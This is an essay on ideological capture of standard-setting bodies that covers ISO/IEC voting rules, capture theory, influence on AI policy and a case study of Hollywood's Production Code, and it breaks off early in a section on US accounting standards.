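# Ideological capture of standard-setting bodies, and the claims about AI policy

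## Standards bodies and the meaning of ideological capture

A standards body writes technical or conduct rules for an industry, usually by committee and consensus. The rules cover matters such as the shape of a charging plug, the records a firm keeps about its computer security, or the tests a product should pass before it goes on sale. Whole industries follow these rules, though few outsiders watch them being written. Economists and political scientists have worried for more than half a century about regulatory capture, the deliberate steering of rules away from the public interest and towards a particular group. In most of their examples the group is an industry. In ideological capture, it is a movement with a shared worldview, whether or not the movement profits.

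People in AI policy have made this charge against several groups. Some make it against effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, part of which prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. Others make it against technology investors who think most AI regulation does harm, or against the AI companies, which help write rules for their own products. Whether any of these charges is correct depends on how such rules are made and what would count as proof.

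### What the bodies do

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defines a standard as a commonly agreed way of doing something, such as designing a product or organising information. Many standards are technical, like the specification for the USB-C connector. Management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, cover the procedures an organisation should have and how it should handle risk. A list of principles like fairness and transparency is not yet a standard, because a developer cannot tell from it what to do. Somebody has to turn the principles into steps, and whoever does so makes much of the policy.

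Trade associations represent the firms in an industry. They lobby governments and sometimes write codes of conduct for their members. Standards bodies usually have a wider membership, though it varies a lot. Mueller and Yoo note that some are consortia made up mostly of companies, while many others also include academics and civil society groups. A self-regulatory organisation sets and enforces rules for its own members, with or without government supervision. A well-known example is FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. An industry can also acquire a standard without a committee, as it did when so many AI developers built on CUDA, the chip company NVIDIA's computing platform, that it became almost indispensable.

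Standards are voluntary when published, but laws, trade rules, contracts and courts can later give them force. A legislature or agency can cite a standard in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Since 1996, American law has directed federal agencies to use privately written consensus standards where practical. The European Union attaches legal benefits to harmonised standards. World Trade Organization rules give international standards a special status, so a country that departs from one may have to justify doing so. Contracts can also require compliance, as when a hospital buying software insists that the supplier hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Courts sometimes treat a standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

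### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are the best-known makers of international standards. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. ISO and IEC now publish a single shared rulebook, the first in their history (ISO/IEC, 2026). For each committee, a national body chooses either to participate, which obliges it to vote and contribute, or to observe.

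A project starts with a proposal, which can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat or an outside organisation with the right kind of liaison status, among others. The proposer names a project leader and should provide a first working draft, or at least an outline. Participating members then normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four of them must also promise experts for the work (five in a committee with 17 or more participating members). A vote against does not count unless the national body gives a reason.

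The experts form a working group under a convenor and write until they agree on a draft. National bodies appoint most of the experts, who serve in a personal capacity and not as representatives of their countries. The committee's members then normally have eight weeks to comment on the draft, and the committee must respond to every comment.

No vote is required at this point. The chair consults the committee's secretary and judges whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The leadership also decides case by case who counts as a concerned interest. It must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but it need not succeed. A dissatisfied party can appeal. The chair, working with the secretariat and the project leader or convenor,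 can also skip the committee stage, although the rules discourage this where it could compromise consensus or quality.

The enquiry ballot comes next. Every national body has 12 weeks to vote, whatever its status in the committee. A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it may send the revised text to a final six-week ballot under the same thresholds. After that vote, it can fix errors but cannot change the technical content.

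### What a ballot can and cannot do

A draft passes only if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If 20 participating members vote and nobody else does, the draft needs 14 votes in favour, because two thirds of 20 is 13.3. Under that threshold alone, it would take seven opponents to block the draft. But six can block it under the one-quarter limit, because a quarter of 20 is five.

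The number of votes needed to block a standard depends on how many national bodies vote, because the one-quarter limit applies to all of them, including those that take no part in the committee.

| Participating members (for–against) | Other national bodies (for–against) | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15–5 | none vote | 75% | 25% | passes |
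| 14–6 | none vote | 70% | 30% | fails |
| 14–6 | 4–0 | 70% | 25% | passes |
| 13–7 | 10–0 | 65% | 23% | fails |
| 20–0 | 0–7 | 100% | 26% | fails |

If six of a committee's 20 participating members oppose a draft, four votes in favor from outside the committee are enough to pass it. Seven outside votes against can block a draft that all 20 members support. Abstentions are not counted, so if four of the 20 abstain and no outsiders vote, five votes against are enough to block a draft.

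These margins have mattered in practice. Draft standard 29500, for Microsoft's Office Open XML document format, failed its ballot in September 2007. After a meeting to address the comments, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes, and the draft passed. Quality Digest reported the final vote as 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all national bodies against.

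Still, a minority of votes can only block a draft. A national body may not vote yes on condition that the text changes. If it votes no, it must give technical reasons or its vote is not counted, so a member that dislikes a draft on principle must find something technical to object to. It can also attach comments, but the committee's secretary decides how to deal with them, in consultation with the chair and the project leader. The working group therefore chooses the wording, and its members may come from only four or five countries.

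The rules there favor sustained participation. A chair can serve at most nine years, but a working group convenor can be reappointed every three years without limit. A participating member loses that status if it misses two committee meetings in a row, has no expert assigned to the work, and does not correct this after a reminder. A member that fails to vote on a required ballot can also lose its status. Convenors also report inactive experts, who can lose their seats and be ineligible for a year. These rules are sensible for getting work done, but they also give a group that can pay someone to attend meetings, read every draft and answer every comment for several years more influence than one that only sends a letter at the ballot.

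Consumer groups are usually the ones held back by the cost of taking part. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, encourages them to include consumers but does not require them to pay for it, though some do and ANSI has a fund that helps (ANSI, 2025). A well-financed movement can afford to supply experts, either through a national body or through a non-profit organisation with liaison status, which must be approved by two thirds of the participating members who vote. Some liaison organisations can propose new projects as well as nominate experts.

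### Balanced committees

ANSI's main safeguard is a rule about who sits on the committee that approves a standard. Developers must aim for balance by seeking participants from diverse interest categories, typically producers, users and a general-interest group. No category, individual or organisation may dominate. The usual test of balance is that no category holds more than a third of the seats for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard.

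*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces balance requirements to antitrust law, trade law, public procurement and institutional habit, and finds no generally accepted definition of balance. Practice differs between bodies, sometimes greatly.

Stakeholder categories are hard to apply to ideological capture because of what they measure. In a dispute over forensic document examiners, who compare handwriting and inks, an appellant argued that committee members with similar training should count as a separate stakeholder group. The AAFS Standards Board (2026), the standards arm of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, replied that ANSI's requirement concerns materially affected interests, not people's education, certificates or employment histories. It added that the complaint contained no evidence that people with similar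 training share views or act together.

That is a reasonable answer, since a body that sorted its members by opinion would have to interrogate them, and people who trained together do disagree. But without such sorting, a committee could satisfy the balance rule with a producer, a user and an academic who all belong to the same movement. The rule can stop manufacturers from outvoting their customers, though it does little to counter a worldview they share.

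### From Stigler to a standard of proof

People suspected that regulators were captured before there was a theory of capture. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railroad regulator. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Historians have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture.

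The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in 1971. In Stigler's account, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. The usual explanation is that a few firms with a lot to gain can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Stigler's examples included state weight limits for trucks and occupational licensing, where rules can keep competitors out. Stigler also proposed inferring a regulation's true purpose from who gains and who loses from it.

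This method is flawed because it nearly always identifies a culprit. The economist Roger Noll objected that any regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Neither Olney's prediction nor Stigler's inference shows that those with a motive or a benefit did anything that affected the outcome.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as the process, or its result, by which regulation is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. They argue that a claim of capture should include a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, and show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. It should also show that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable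 part of the shift. They think few if any cases meet all these requirements. Their closest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the airline business, but even there they find industry action hard to prove.

A correlation between an agency's decisions and what an industry wants is evidence of capture, but not proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, list several innocent explanations: the agency may be giving the industry ordinary representation or weighing real features of its firms, or the industry's interest may coincide with the public's on that question.

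Carpenter and Moss accept that this high bar may cause them to miss real cases, but they think seeing capture where there is none is a far more common error. Research on the US Food and Drug Administration supports them. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* reports that interest groups were more likely to call a rulemaking captured when they had not got their way. An accusation of capture from any group is therefore weak evidence by itself.

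Two of their distinctions are also useful outside government. The first is between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, a special interest reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation, while under strong capture the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation entirely. The second is between capture that tightens rules and capture that loosens them. They call the loosening kind corrosive capture, in which firms make a regulation less strict, or less strictly enforced, than would be in the public interest. A movement that blocks rules could therefore be engaged in capture, as could one that writes them.

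In a note, they also allow that the captor could be a group other than an industry. Labour unions or certain activists might value safety or the environment more than the public does, and could pull regulation towards their own preference. They write little more about activists in their book.

### Culture, belief and mixed motives

Regulators can favor the firms they oversee without being bribed or offered jobs. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, examined American bank regulators before 2007, who repeatedly relaxed rules in ways that suited banks, apparently believing that this served the public. Kwak attributes this to cultural capture, influence that works through shared and mostly unstated understandings. It has three mechanisms. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group (identity), people they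 look up to (status), or people in their social networks (relationships).

The experimental evidence is suggestive, though it comes from outside regulation. In one study, officer trainees in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though platoon assignment was random. In another, people labeled "stars", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz, got better offers in a bargaining game, even though the labels were in effect random. Kwak argues that a regulator may feel these influences all at once when meeting a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much, and has children at the same school as the regulator's.

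Kwak acknowledges that cultural capture is hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part is separating it from "plain old ideology", meaning regulators who act on their own view of the world. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully conceded the identification problem, because regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them.

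The difficulty is greater for an ideological movement because the ideology itself is under investigation. The nearest precedent in this literature is the US Environmental Protection Agency. People with strong views about the environment probably seek jobs there, and some critics say that environmental groups have captured it. Other scholars dispute this. Kwak mainly contrasts the agency with bank regulators, since its staff identify with its mission rather than with the firms they regulate. An agency staffed by believers can look captured or healthy, depending on whether the observer opposes or supports it.

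Engstrom (2013) takes the objection further, arguing that solid evidence for the materialist version of capture is hard to find and that the non-materialist version "begins to resemble, upon further examination, the marketplace of ideas", where some ideas win and others lose. If every win counts as capture, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

Ideological and commercial motives also often favor the same rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers had both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, and the bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition. The two groups did not have to conspire, and politicians could side with the bootleggers while quoting the Baptists. Yandle's model does not establish which group was decisive. A rule that both a movement and some firms wanted is therefore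 poor evidence of ideological capture until someone works out whether the firms would have got it anyway.

### The four tests

Engstrom's objection needs an answer before the word "capture" can be useful. Persuasion is clearly not capture. If a committee finds a group's argument and evidence convincing, it has done its job, even if it later turns out to be wrong. Expertise is less clear-cut. A committee on AI testing needs people who know how to test AI systems, and if most of them come from one movement or a handful of companies, the committee will hear their assumptions along with their knowledge. That is a reason to look closely, but it does not establish capture. In ordinary advocacy, such as lobbying or a letter-writing campaign, a group pursues its preferred rule by means its opponents can also use. Money gives some groups an advantage, but the result can still be a good rule.

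Capture requires more than any of these. Someone must have deliberately steered the rules, succeeded, and harmed the public by doing so. Carpenter and Moss set a standard for capture by industries, and adapting it to movements gives four questions.

1. Did a movement act on purpose?
2. Did the rules change its way?
3. Do other explanations fit less well?
4. Did the public lose?

Purpose should be easier to show for a movement than for a firm, because movements publish their aims and recruit people to pursue them. A shared background is not enough to show it because, as the forensic standards board argued, people with the same training may neither agree nor act together. Better evidence would be a grant made to place staff on a committee, or a plan to change a particular clause.

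The best evidence that a movement has changed the rules is a comparison of the draft before and after the movement's people arrived. Changes in tone, conference topics or who gets invited to meetings may well matter, but they are changes in influence. They become changes in rules only when they alter something binding, or something that others will treat as binding.

For most claims of capture, the main difficulty will probably be ruling out other explanations. The committee may have responded to an accident or new evidence, firms may have wanted the rule for their own reasons, or the members may have already held the view. Timing can help distinguish capture from these alternatives, as can a comparison with similar bodies that the movement never entered.

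Public loss is the most contentious of the four tests, because the members of a movement generally believe they are serving the public. Neither their sincerity nor a bad outcome settles whether the public lost. Kwak makes the point about outcomes in discussing finance, where deregulation had plausible defenders at the time and a policy that ended in disaster might in theory have been a good bet. The test therefore requires an explicit account of what the public stood to gain or lose, judged by what people could know when they wrote the rule. A case that passes the other three tests but fails this one is successful advocacy rather than capture. Where reasonable accounts conflict, the movement may have won an argument about values.

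### Two catalogues of influence on AI policy

Researchers have begun to list the ways groups influence AI policy, so far looking mainly at companies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) carried out 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They sorted industry influence into 15 mechanisms, including lobbying, campaign donations, the revolving door, and the mechanisms of identity, status and relationships that Kwak describes. One mechanism, private regulator capture, covers influence over auditors and standards bodies whose work regulators then adopt.

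Interviewees most often named agenda-setting as important, in 15 of the 17 interviews. The term covers attempts to decide which problems policymakers discuss and how they frame them, for instance by presenting regulation as a matter for the businesses that use an AI model rather than its developer. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and selective control of information in nine. One interviewee suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies.

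Two other results don't fit the popular account. Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none, which is corrosive capture, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Nor did most of them think that American AI policy was already captured. The interviewees also named 14 goals for regulation in the public interest, which suggests that the public-loss test will be hard to apply.

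The study records what informed people believed, and its design limits what can be concluded from the numbers. Wei and colleagues found interviewees partly through their own contacts and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They also showed each interviewee a table of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, so the count for agenda-setting partly reflects what people recognised on a list. Ten of the 17 interviews were with civil society organisations, including a foundation that makes grants in technology policy. Such organisations are well placed to watch companies, but they also compete with them for influence, and the interviewers did not ask about influence by organisations of this kind.

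In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew 27 patterns of corporate capture from research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted a pattern. The most common involved what they call narrative capture, chiefly the claim that regulation stifles innovation and complaints about red tape. Another large group concerned violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

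Two and a half cases per article is a lot, and the patterns give other researchers something definite to look for. But the count covers reported episodes that resemble a known tactic, whether or not they changed a rule. It also probably favors narrative capture, because articles about summits and legislative fights are full of public arguments, while a quiet edit to a technical annex would rarely make the news. Of the four tests, the count is mostly relevant to purpose and only slightly to effect. A company that publicly argues that a rule would stifle innovation may be engaged in capture or in ordinary advocacy, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone.

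### When the influencer is a movement

Most of these mechanisms carry over from companies to movements with small changes. A foundation can pay for research as easily as a company can, and a fellowship can put someone in a government office much as the revolving door does. Agenda-setting may suit a movement even better, since it offers ideas. Influence through identity and relationships should also be stronger, at least where members live, work and socialise together.

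Profit gives researchers a rough guide to what a company wants and how much it would pay to get it, but they have no such guide for a worldview. It is also unclear who belongs to an ideological movement. Lobbying registers list clients and employers but not beliefs, and a person can take a movement's money without sharing its philosophy, or vice versa. Critics can exploit this vagueness by counting everyone with a distant connection as a member, and movements can exploit it by disowning anyone who becomes embarrassing.

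Industry organisations hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in the United States in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. A movement might still prevail through well-placed people and good timing, but anyone who claims a movement had influence also has to explain how it overcame that many opponents, or why some of them were on its side.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It took shape in the late 2000s, largely around philosophers at Oxford and charity researchers in the United States, and the causes it favoured early on included mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Part of the movement later prioritised catastrophic risks, especially from engineered diseases and AI. The largest donor to EA-linked AI work is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its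 money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Many EAs still focus mainly on global poverty or animal welfare, and many people who work on AI risk have never called themselves EAs.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Defenders such as the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be far more of them, and that some choices made now could determine whether they live at all. If so, preventing human extinction would be extraordinarily valuable. Critics reply that nobody can predict effects so far ahead, and that pursuing tiny chances of vast benefits could crowd out the needs of people alive today. Longtermism overlaps with effective altruism but is separate from it. A person can also want strict rules for AI without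 being a longtermist, since a catastrophe in the next decade would kill people who already exist.

Accelerationism, in the sense that matters for AI policy, is the view that faster technological progress is itself the main good and that most AI regulation does harm. Its best-known online form, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", appeared in 2022, partly in opposition to EA. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a wider audience with a manifesto for what he called techno-optimism, in which he argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he also has a financial interest in the policies he believes in.

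## Hollywood's Production Code, 1930 to 1968

The Motion Picture Production Code was a set of moral rules for how American films could show crime, sex, religion and bad language. The industry's trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, adopted it in 1930, and the industry kept it, with growing reluctance, until 1968. The association was usually called the Hays Office, after its president, Will Hays. A Jesuit priest drafted the Code, a Catholic publisher brought it to the industry, and for twenty years a Catholic journalist ran the office that enforced it. The case looks very much like ideological capture, though Hays and the studios had their own reasons for wanting a code.

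### A trade association under attack

The major film companies founded the association in 1922 and hired Hays, a Republican politician, to run it. Maltby argues in *The Production Code and the Hays Office* that the association's main concern was antitrust law. The largest companies made films, distributed them and owned the best cinemas, and Congress or a court might break them up.

Censorship was a lesser but constant worry. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that states could censor films, and after 1921 seven states did, as did many towns. More than 60 per cent of domestic sales came from places with an official censor. In 1927 the association published a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", compiled from what state and foreign censors usually cut, but studios could ignore it. Once films had sound, cutting a finished print put the speech out of step with the picture, so producers wanted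 firmer guidance before they started filming.

By 1929 Hays also faced a revolt by independent cinema owners, who resented block booking, under which a distributor sold films only in bundles. They told angry parents that the practice forced them to show smut. Much of the Protestant press took up the complaint, often in antisemitic terms, and joined the cinema owners in asking for federal regulation. For Hays's members, promising cleaner films was cheaper than giving way on block booking, which would have cost them a lot of money.

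### Two drafts

Martin Quigley published a trade paper for cinema owners in Chicago, where the association's lawyer was courting the Catholic archbishop, Cardinal George Mundelein, hoping to get the city's censorship ordinance repealed. Quigley proposed a code based on moral principles and recruited Daniel Lord to write it. Lord was a Jesuit from St. Louis who led a national Catholic youth movement and had advised the director Cecil B. DeMille on a film about Jesus. *Daniel Lord and the Motion Picture Production Code* (Werner, 2022) describes a late-night meeting in the autumn of 1929 between Lord, Quigley and FitzGeorge Dinneen, a Chicago priest who had organised boycotts of local cinemas. Lord then went home and wrote a draft.

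Quigley later claimed to be the author. Werner is Lord's biographer and plainly sympathetic to him, but the evidence is good. In November 1929 Quigley wrote to Lord acknowledging "your final draft of our code".

Irving Thalberg, head of production at MGM, helped write a competing draft, which held that films existed only to entertain and that people exaggerated their moral influence. Lord thought films could improve mankind if they presented good characters as examples. Thalberg was thinking of the adults who filled the studios' big city cinemas, which brought in 70 per cent of revenue, while Lord was thinking of children in small towns. Lord presented his version to the producers on 10 February 1930, and the association adopted a shortened code on 31 March.

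Most of the Code's detailed rules came from the 1927 list, with new clauses on liquor, adultery, vulgarity and obscenity. Lord's influence is clearest in the three general principles at the top, which forbade any picture that would lower its viewers' moral standards, required films to present "correct standards of life", and barred ridicule of law, "natural or human". Maltby considers only the reference to natural law distinctively Catholic. The Code's ban on showing sexual relationships between Black and white people also came from the 1927 list, and Werner notes that Lord's draft does not include it.

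The association left Lord's moral reasoning out of the published Code, and both sides agreed to keep the Catholics' part secret. They also kept quiet about the enforcement procedure, which was weak. Studios did not have to submit scripts. A jury of production heads from the member companies settled disputes, and each juror knew that a colleague might soon be judging one of his own films.

### Enforcement before 1934

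Maltby argues that the Code's rules were applied before 1934, although film fans often call those years "pre-Code" Hollywood. Jason Joy, who reviewed films for the association, negotiated many changes, and official censors made 30 to 50 per cent fewer deletions because of the Code. In September 1931 the association made script submission compulsory, and the producers' own body banned new gangster films.

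But the Depression was emptying cinemas, and films about sex sold tickets. In September 1932 Joy told Hays that, of the 111 pictures in production, 24 of the most prominent dealt with illicit sex. Studios added moral endings to many pictures to comply with the letter of the Code. The producers' jury could also be lenient. That December it passed an adaptation of *A Farewell to Arms* on the grounds that the novel's quality excused the breach.

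Joseph Breen, a Catholic journalist, had organised Catholic publicity for the Code in 1930. He moved to Hollywood in January 1932 to manage the association's publicity, and by August 1933 he was in effect running its film reviews. He also wrote constantly to Quigley, Lord and Wilfrid Parsons, editor of the Jesuit weekly *America*. He told Parsons that nobody in Hollywood cared about the Code, and he abused the Jewish studio executives in viciously antisemitic language. Breen concluded that only outside pressure would make the producers obey, and he began organising it while on the association's payroll.

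### The Legion of Decency

The correspondents first considered a national week of protest. By late August 1933 Breen had persuaded the bishop of Los Angeles to ask his fellow bishops to condemn bad films at their November meeting. Parsons arranged for the pope's new representative in the United States to call for a campaign before that meeting. The bishops set up a committee, which took advice from Parsons and, through him, from Breen and Quigley. On 11 April 1934 the committee announced the Legion of Decency, whose members signed a pledge to stay away from films that offended decency and Christian morality.

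The Legion began as little more than a publicity campaign, meant to frighten the producers without doing them much economic harm. In March Breen had drawn up a plan to threaten boycotts in cities where a major company owned many cinemas. The only boycott of any size took place in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros., the last studio still resisting him, had extensive holdings. Receipts in the city reportedly fell by 40 per cent. Throughout May, Breen, who was helping to run the campaign, sent studio heads almost daily bulletins about the danger it posed.

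On 13 June the association's board gave in. It abolished the producers' jury, renamed the reviewing office the Production Code Administration and made Breen its director. The bishops' committee asked for one addition, a $25,000 fine for violations, and the board agreed on 3 July.

### How the Breen office worked

A studio sent its script to Breen's staff, who had to reply within 72 hours with a letter listing their objections. The letter was formally only advice, however harsh it was. Writers often put in lines they expected to lose, to trade for something they wanted to keep. The studio then shot the film and submitted the finished print, which Breen could refuse to certify. The studio could appeal only to the association's board.

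Member companies had agreed not to distribute a film without a certificate. The fine for breaking this agreement later drew much attention, but the association never collected it, and trying to would probably have broken antitrust law. The real sanction was commercial, since the member companies also controlled the cinemas that earned most of the money and an independent producer could not easily bypass them.

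Howard Hughes challenged the association in court in 1946, after it moved to withdraw the certificate of his western *The Outlaw* because he had defied its advertising rules. He failed to get an injunction. Motion Picture Herald (1946), Quigley's own magazine, noted that Hughes's distribution contract with United Artists depended on the certificate. Variety (1946) reported that nobody had tested the office's legality under antitrust law in the twelve years since it opened.

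### One film: *His Girl Friday*

On 24 August 1939 Breen wrote to Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia Pictures, about the script that became *His Girl Friday*. It was a new version of *The Front Page*, a comedy about reporters covering an execution. Breen found the script broadly acceptable. On his own behalf, he asked only that Columbia cut the word "lousy" and any suggestion that the character Mollie Malloy was a prostitute.

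The other objections were predictions about what others would dislike. British censors would not pass a character who seemed insane. States and countries without the death penalty would probably cut a gallows scene, so the studio should film an alternative. Official censors might remove talk of "production for use" and of abolishing the profit system. In a separate letter, Breen warned that the portrayal of reporters could offend newspapers, whose trade bodies had already complained about the 1931 film of the play.

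Five days later Breen met the producer, Sam Briskin, and the director, Howard Hawks. They agreed to play Williams as "a confused soul" and to cut the drunken newspapermen. The film kept the talk of "production for use" as a joke about why Williams had fired a gun. Breen was mostly protecting Columbia's sales, and very little in this exchange had to do with Catholic morals.

*Casablanca* is a more direct example of the moral rules at work. In the version Warner first shot, Rick, the hero, kills the Nazi Major Strasser in cold blood. Doherty reports in *Here's Looking at You, Casablanca* that the studio had filmed this without Breen's approval and had to reshoot it so that Strasser draws first. According to letters quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Censorship?*, Breen also objected to the suggestion that Ilsa, the heroine, was married during her affair with Rick. In the finished film, she believes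 at the time that her husband is dead. Doherty shows that Ilsa already left with her husband in the original play and the earliest scripts, so that ending did not originate with Breen.

### Why the Code decayed

In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the major companies in the Paramount antitrust case, and over the next few years they had to sell their cinemas. The new owners had less reason to reject a profitable film for lacking a certificate. In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the Court struck down New York's power to ban "sacrilegious" films and overturned its 1915 decision, giving films free-speech protection. Studios then had less to fear from the official censors the Code was meant to keep away.

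Audiences were also shrinking, and television soon reduced them further. *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, an annotated online edition, reproduces two forewords that the association wrote for the Code. The one in use from December 1944 said that weekly American admissions were more than 85 million and that 99 per cent of smaller companies used Breen's office. The foreword that replaced it in January 1949 gave admissions as more than 75 million and said only that "the great majority" of smaller companies used the office.

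United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without a certificate in 1953, and audiences still saw it. Film Bulletin (1954) reported that Maryland's censors banned the film, but a judge found it neither obscene nor immoral. Breen retired in 1954, and his successor, Geoffrey Shurlock, was more permissive. In 1956 the association revised the code, dropping the ban on interracial relationships and allowing films about drug addiction, subject to conditions. When the Legion complained to Shurlock about *Some Like It Hot* in 1959, he disagreed. In 1961 the association allowed careful treatment of what it called "sex aberrations". It closed the office in November 1968 and moved to ratings, which sort films by the age of the audience instead of trying to make every film fit for everyone.

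### What else could explain the Code

Fear of government censorship explains much about the Code. The studios had copied their 1927 rules from the censors, and by the end of 1932 nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for federal regulation. In March 1933, with the country's banks closed and many people expecting the film industry to go bankrupt, Hays persuaded his board to promise stricter enforcement. Letters to the studios soon became firmer, before the Legion of Decency existed. Some famous restrictions had nothing to do with the Catholics. For example, married couples slept in single beds on screen because the British censors insisted on it.

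The studios' commercial interests explain more. Maltby argues that Hays used Breen and Quigley to get what he already wanted without risking his own position. The Legion's organisers deliberately kept block booking out of their demands, which suited the big companies. Lord thought that Quigley and Breen had betrayed the Legion for the producers' benefit, and Mundelein agreed, though less openly. Wholesome films could also make money. *Little Women*, released in November 1933, was one of that year's biggest successes.

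The producers resisted, however. In August 1932 the executive Joe Schenck told Hays that they would abandon the Code rather than obey its spirit, even if every state introduced censorship. This is evidence against the idea that the industry simply wanted stricter rules. The episode looks more like a case of Baptists and bootleggers, in which the moral campaigners helped Hays and the company heads in New York overrule the people making the films in Hollywood.

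Lord gave the industry even more credit, writing that it had taken "every step of actual initiative", but his own memoir undermines this. In it, Dinneen suggests to Mundelein that the industry censor itself, Mundelein proposes this to the studios' bankers over lunch, and the bankers agree to apply pressure.

Many people outside the Church also wanted cleaner films. In 1934 a *New York Times* critic thanked the Legion for getting rid of a lot of cheap and stupid pictures. But support is much better documented among organised groups than among ordinary filmgoers, who had made Mae West's bawdy comedy *She Done Him Wrong* a hit the year before. Hays warned his members not to ignore "the classes that write, talk, and legislate" just because audiences were buying tickets.

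Without the Catholics, Hollywood would probably still have adopted a code and made it stricter after 1933. It is much less likely that the producers would have given up their jury in June 1934 or handed its power to Breen.

### The four tests

People who allege capture usually have to infer purpose from who benefited, but in this case the organisers wrote their plans down. Their letters show Breen, Quigley and Parsons choosing targets, steering the bishops and hiding their role from the producers. Quigley's correspondence is at Georgetown University, and Lord's draft, with his pencilled notes, is in the Jesuit archives in St. Louis.

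The trade association's records were nearly lost. According to Flinders University Library in Australia, which hosts a digital copy, the association microfilmed its files in 1965 and threw away the originals, and several reels later went missing. Most of the material up to 1939 survives only in copies that Maltby made in the 1980s. Maltby also helped build the digital archive, so the library's history of the association does not independently confirm his account. Other researchers can at least check the archive's 35,000 pages.

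The evidence that the rules changed is almost as good. The 1930 text was a compromise that drew heavily on earlier lists, but the 1934 settlement gave the campaigners the enforcement they had asked for and put one of them in charge. The office's files cover more than 19,500 film projects, according to the Online Archive of California, so historians can often see what Breen demanded and how the studio responded. The third test gives a weaker result, because fear of censorship and the studios' interests explain much of the Code's content and some of its enforcement, though they explain the form that enforcement took in 1934 much less well.

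Hays never gave Breen complete control. In December 1937 Breen proposed to contacts in the Vatican that Catholic pressure on foreign censors could make it unprofitable to produce films about divorce and remarriage or films with communist propaganda. The next year the Justice Department sued the studios under antitrust law, alleging among other things that they used the Code to suppress controversial films. Hays's association responded by narrowing the powers of Breen's office, over Quigley's objections.

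It is harder to say whether the public lost. Any child could walk into any film, so parents had good reason to want some protection, and official censors would have reviewed many films even without the Code. But adults lost franker films about sex and marriage, and Breen also rejected material that showed a US senator as a villain or the police as dishonest. Protecting children did not require any of this, and people could have seen that at the time, since Lord's own explanation of the Code suggested separate cinemas where adults could watch films with difficult themes.

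## Accounting standards and the turn to fair value

Between the 1970s and 2007, American accounting rules, like the Production Code, moved towards one school of thought. The people who gave the Code its final form planned a campaign and wrote their plans down, but the research on the accounting change describes no campaign. Companies increasingly had to report the current selling price of some assets instead of what they had paid for them. The members of the board that writes the rules had come to share a theory of what accounts are for, and several of the newer members came from an industry that liked the result.

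### The board and its paymasters

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules that American companies follow in their published accounts. It is a private body, founded in 1973, but companies with publicly traded shares must follow its standards because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recognises them as authoritative. A non-profit parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, oversees and finances the board and appoints its members. Much of the money comes from a fee that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 imposed on public companies, so they cannot punish the board by withholding their contributions.

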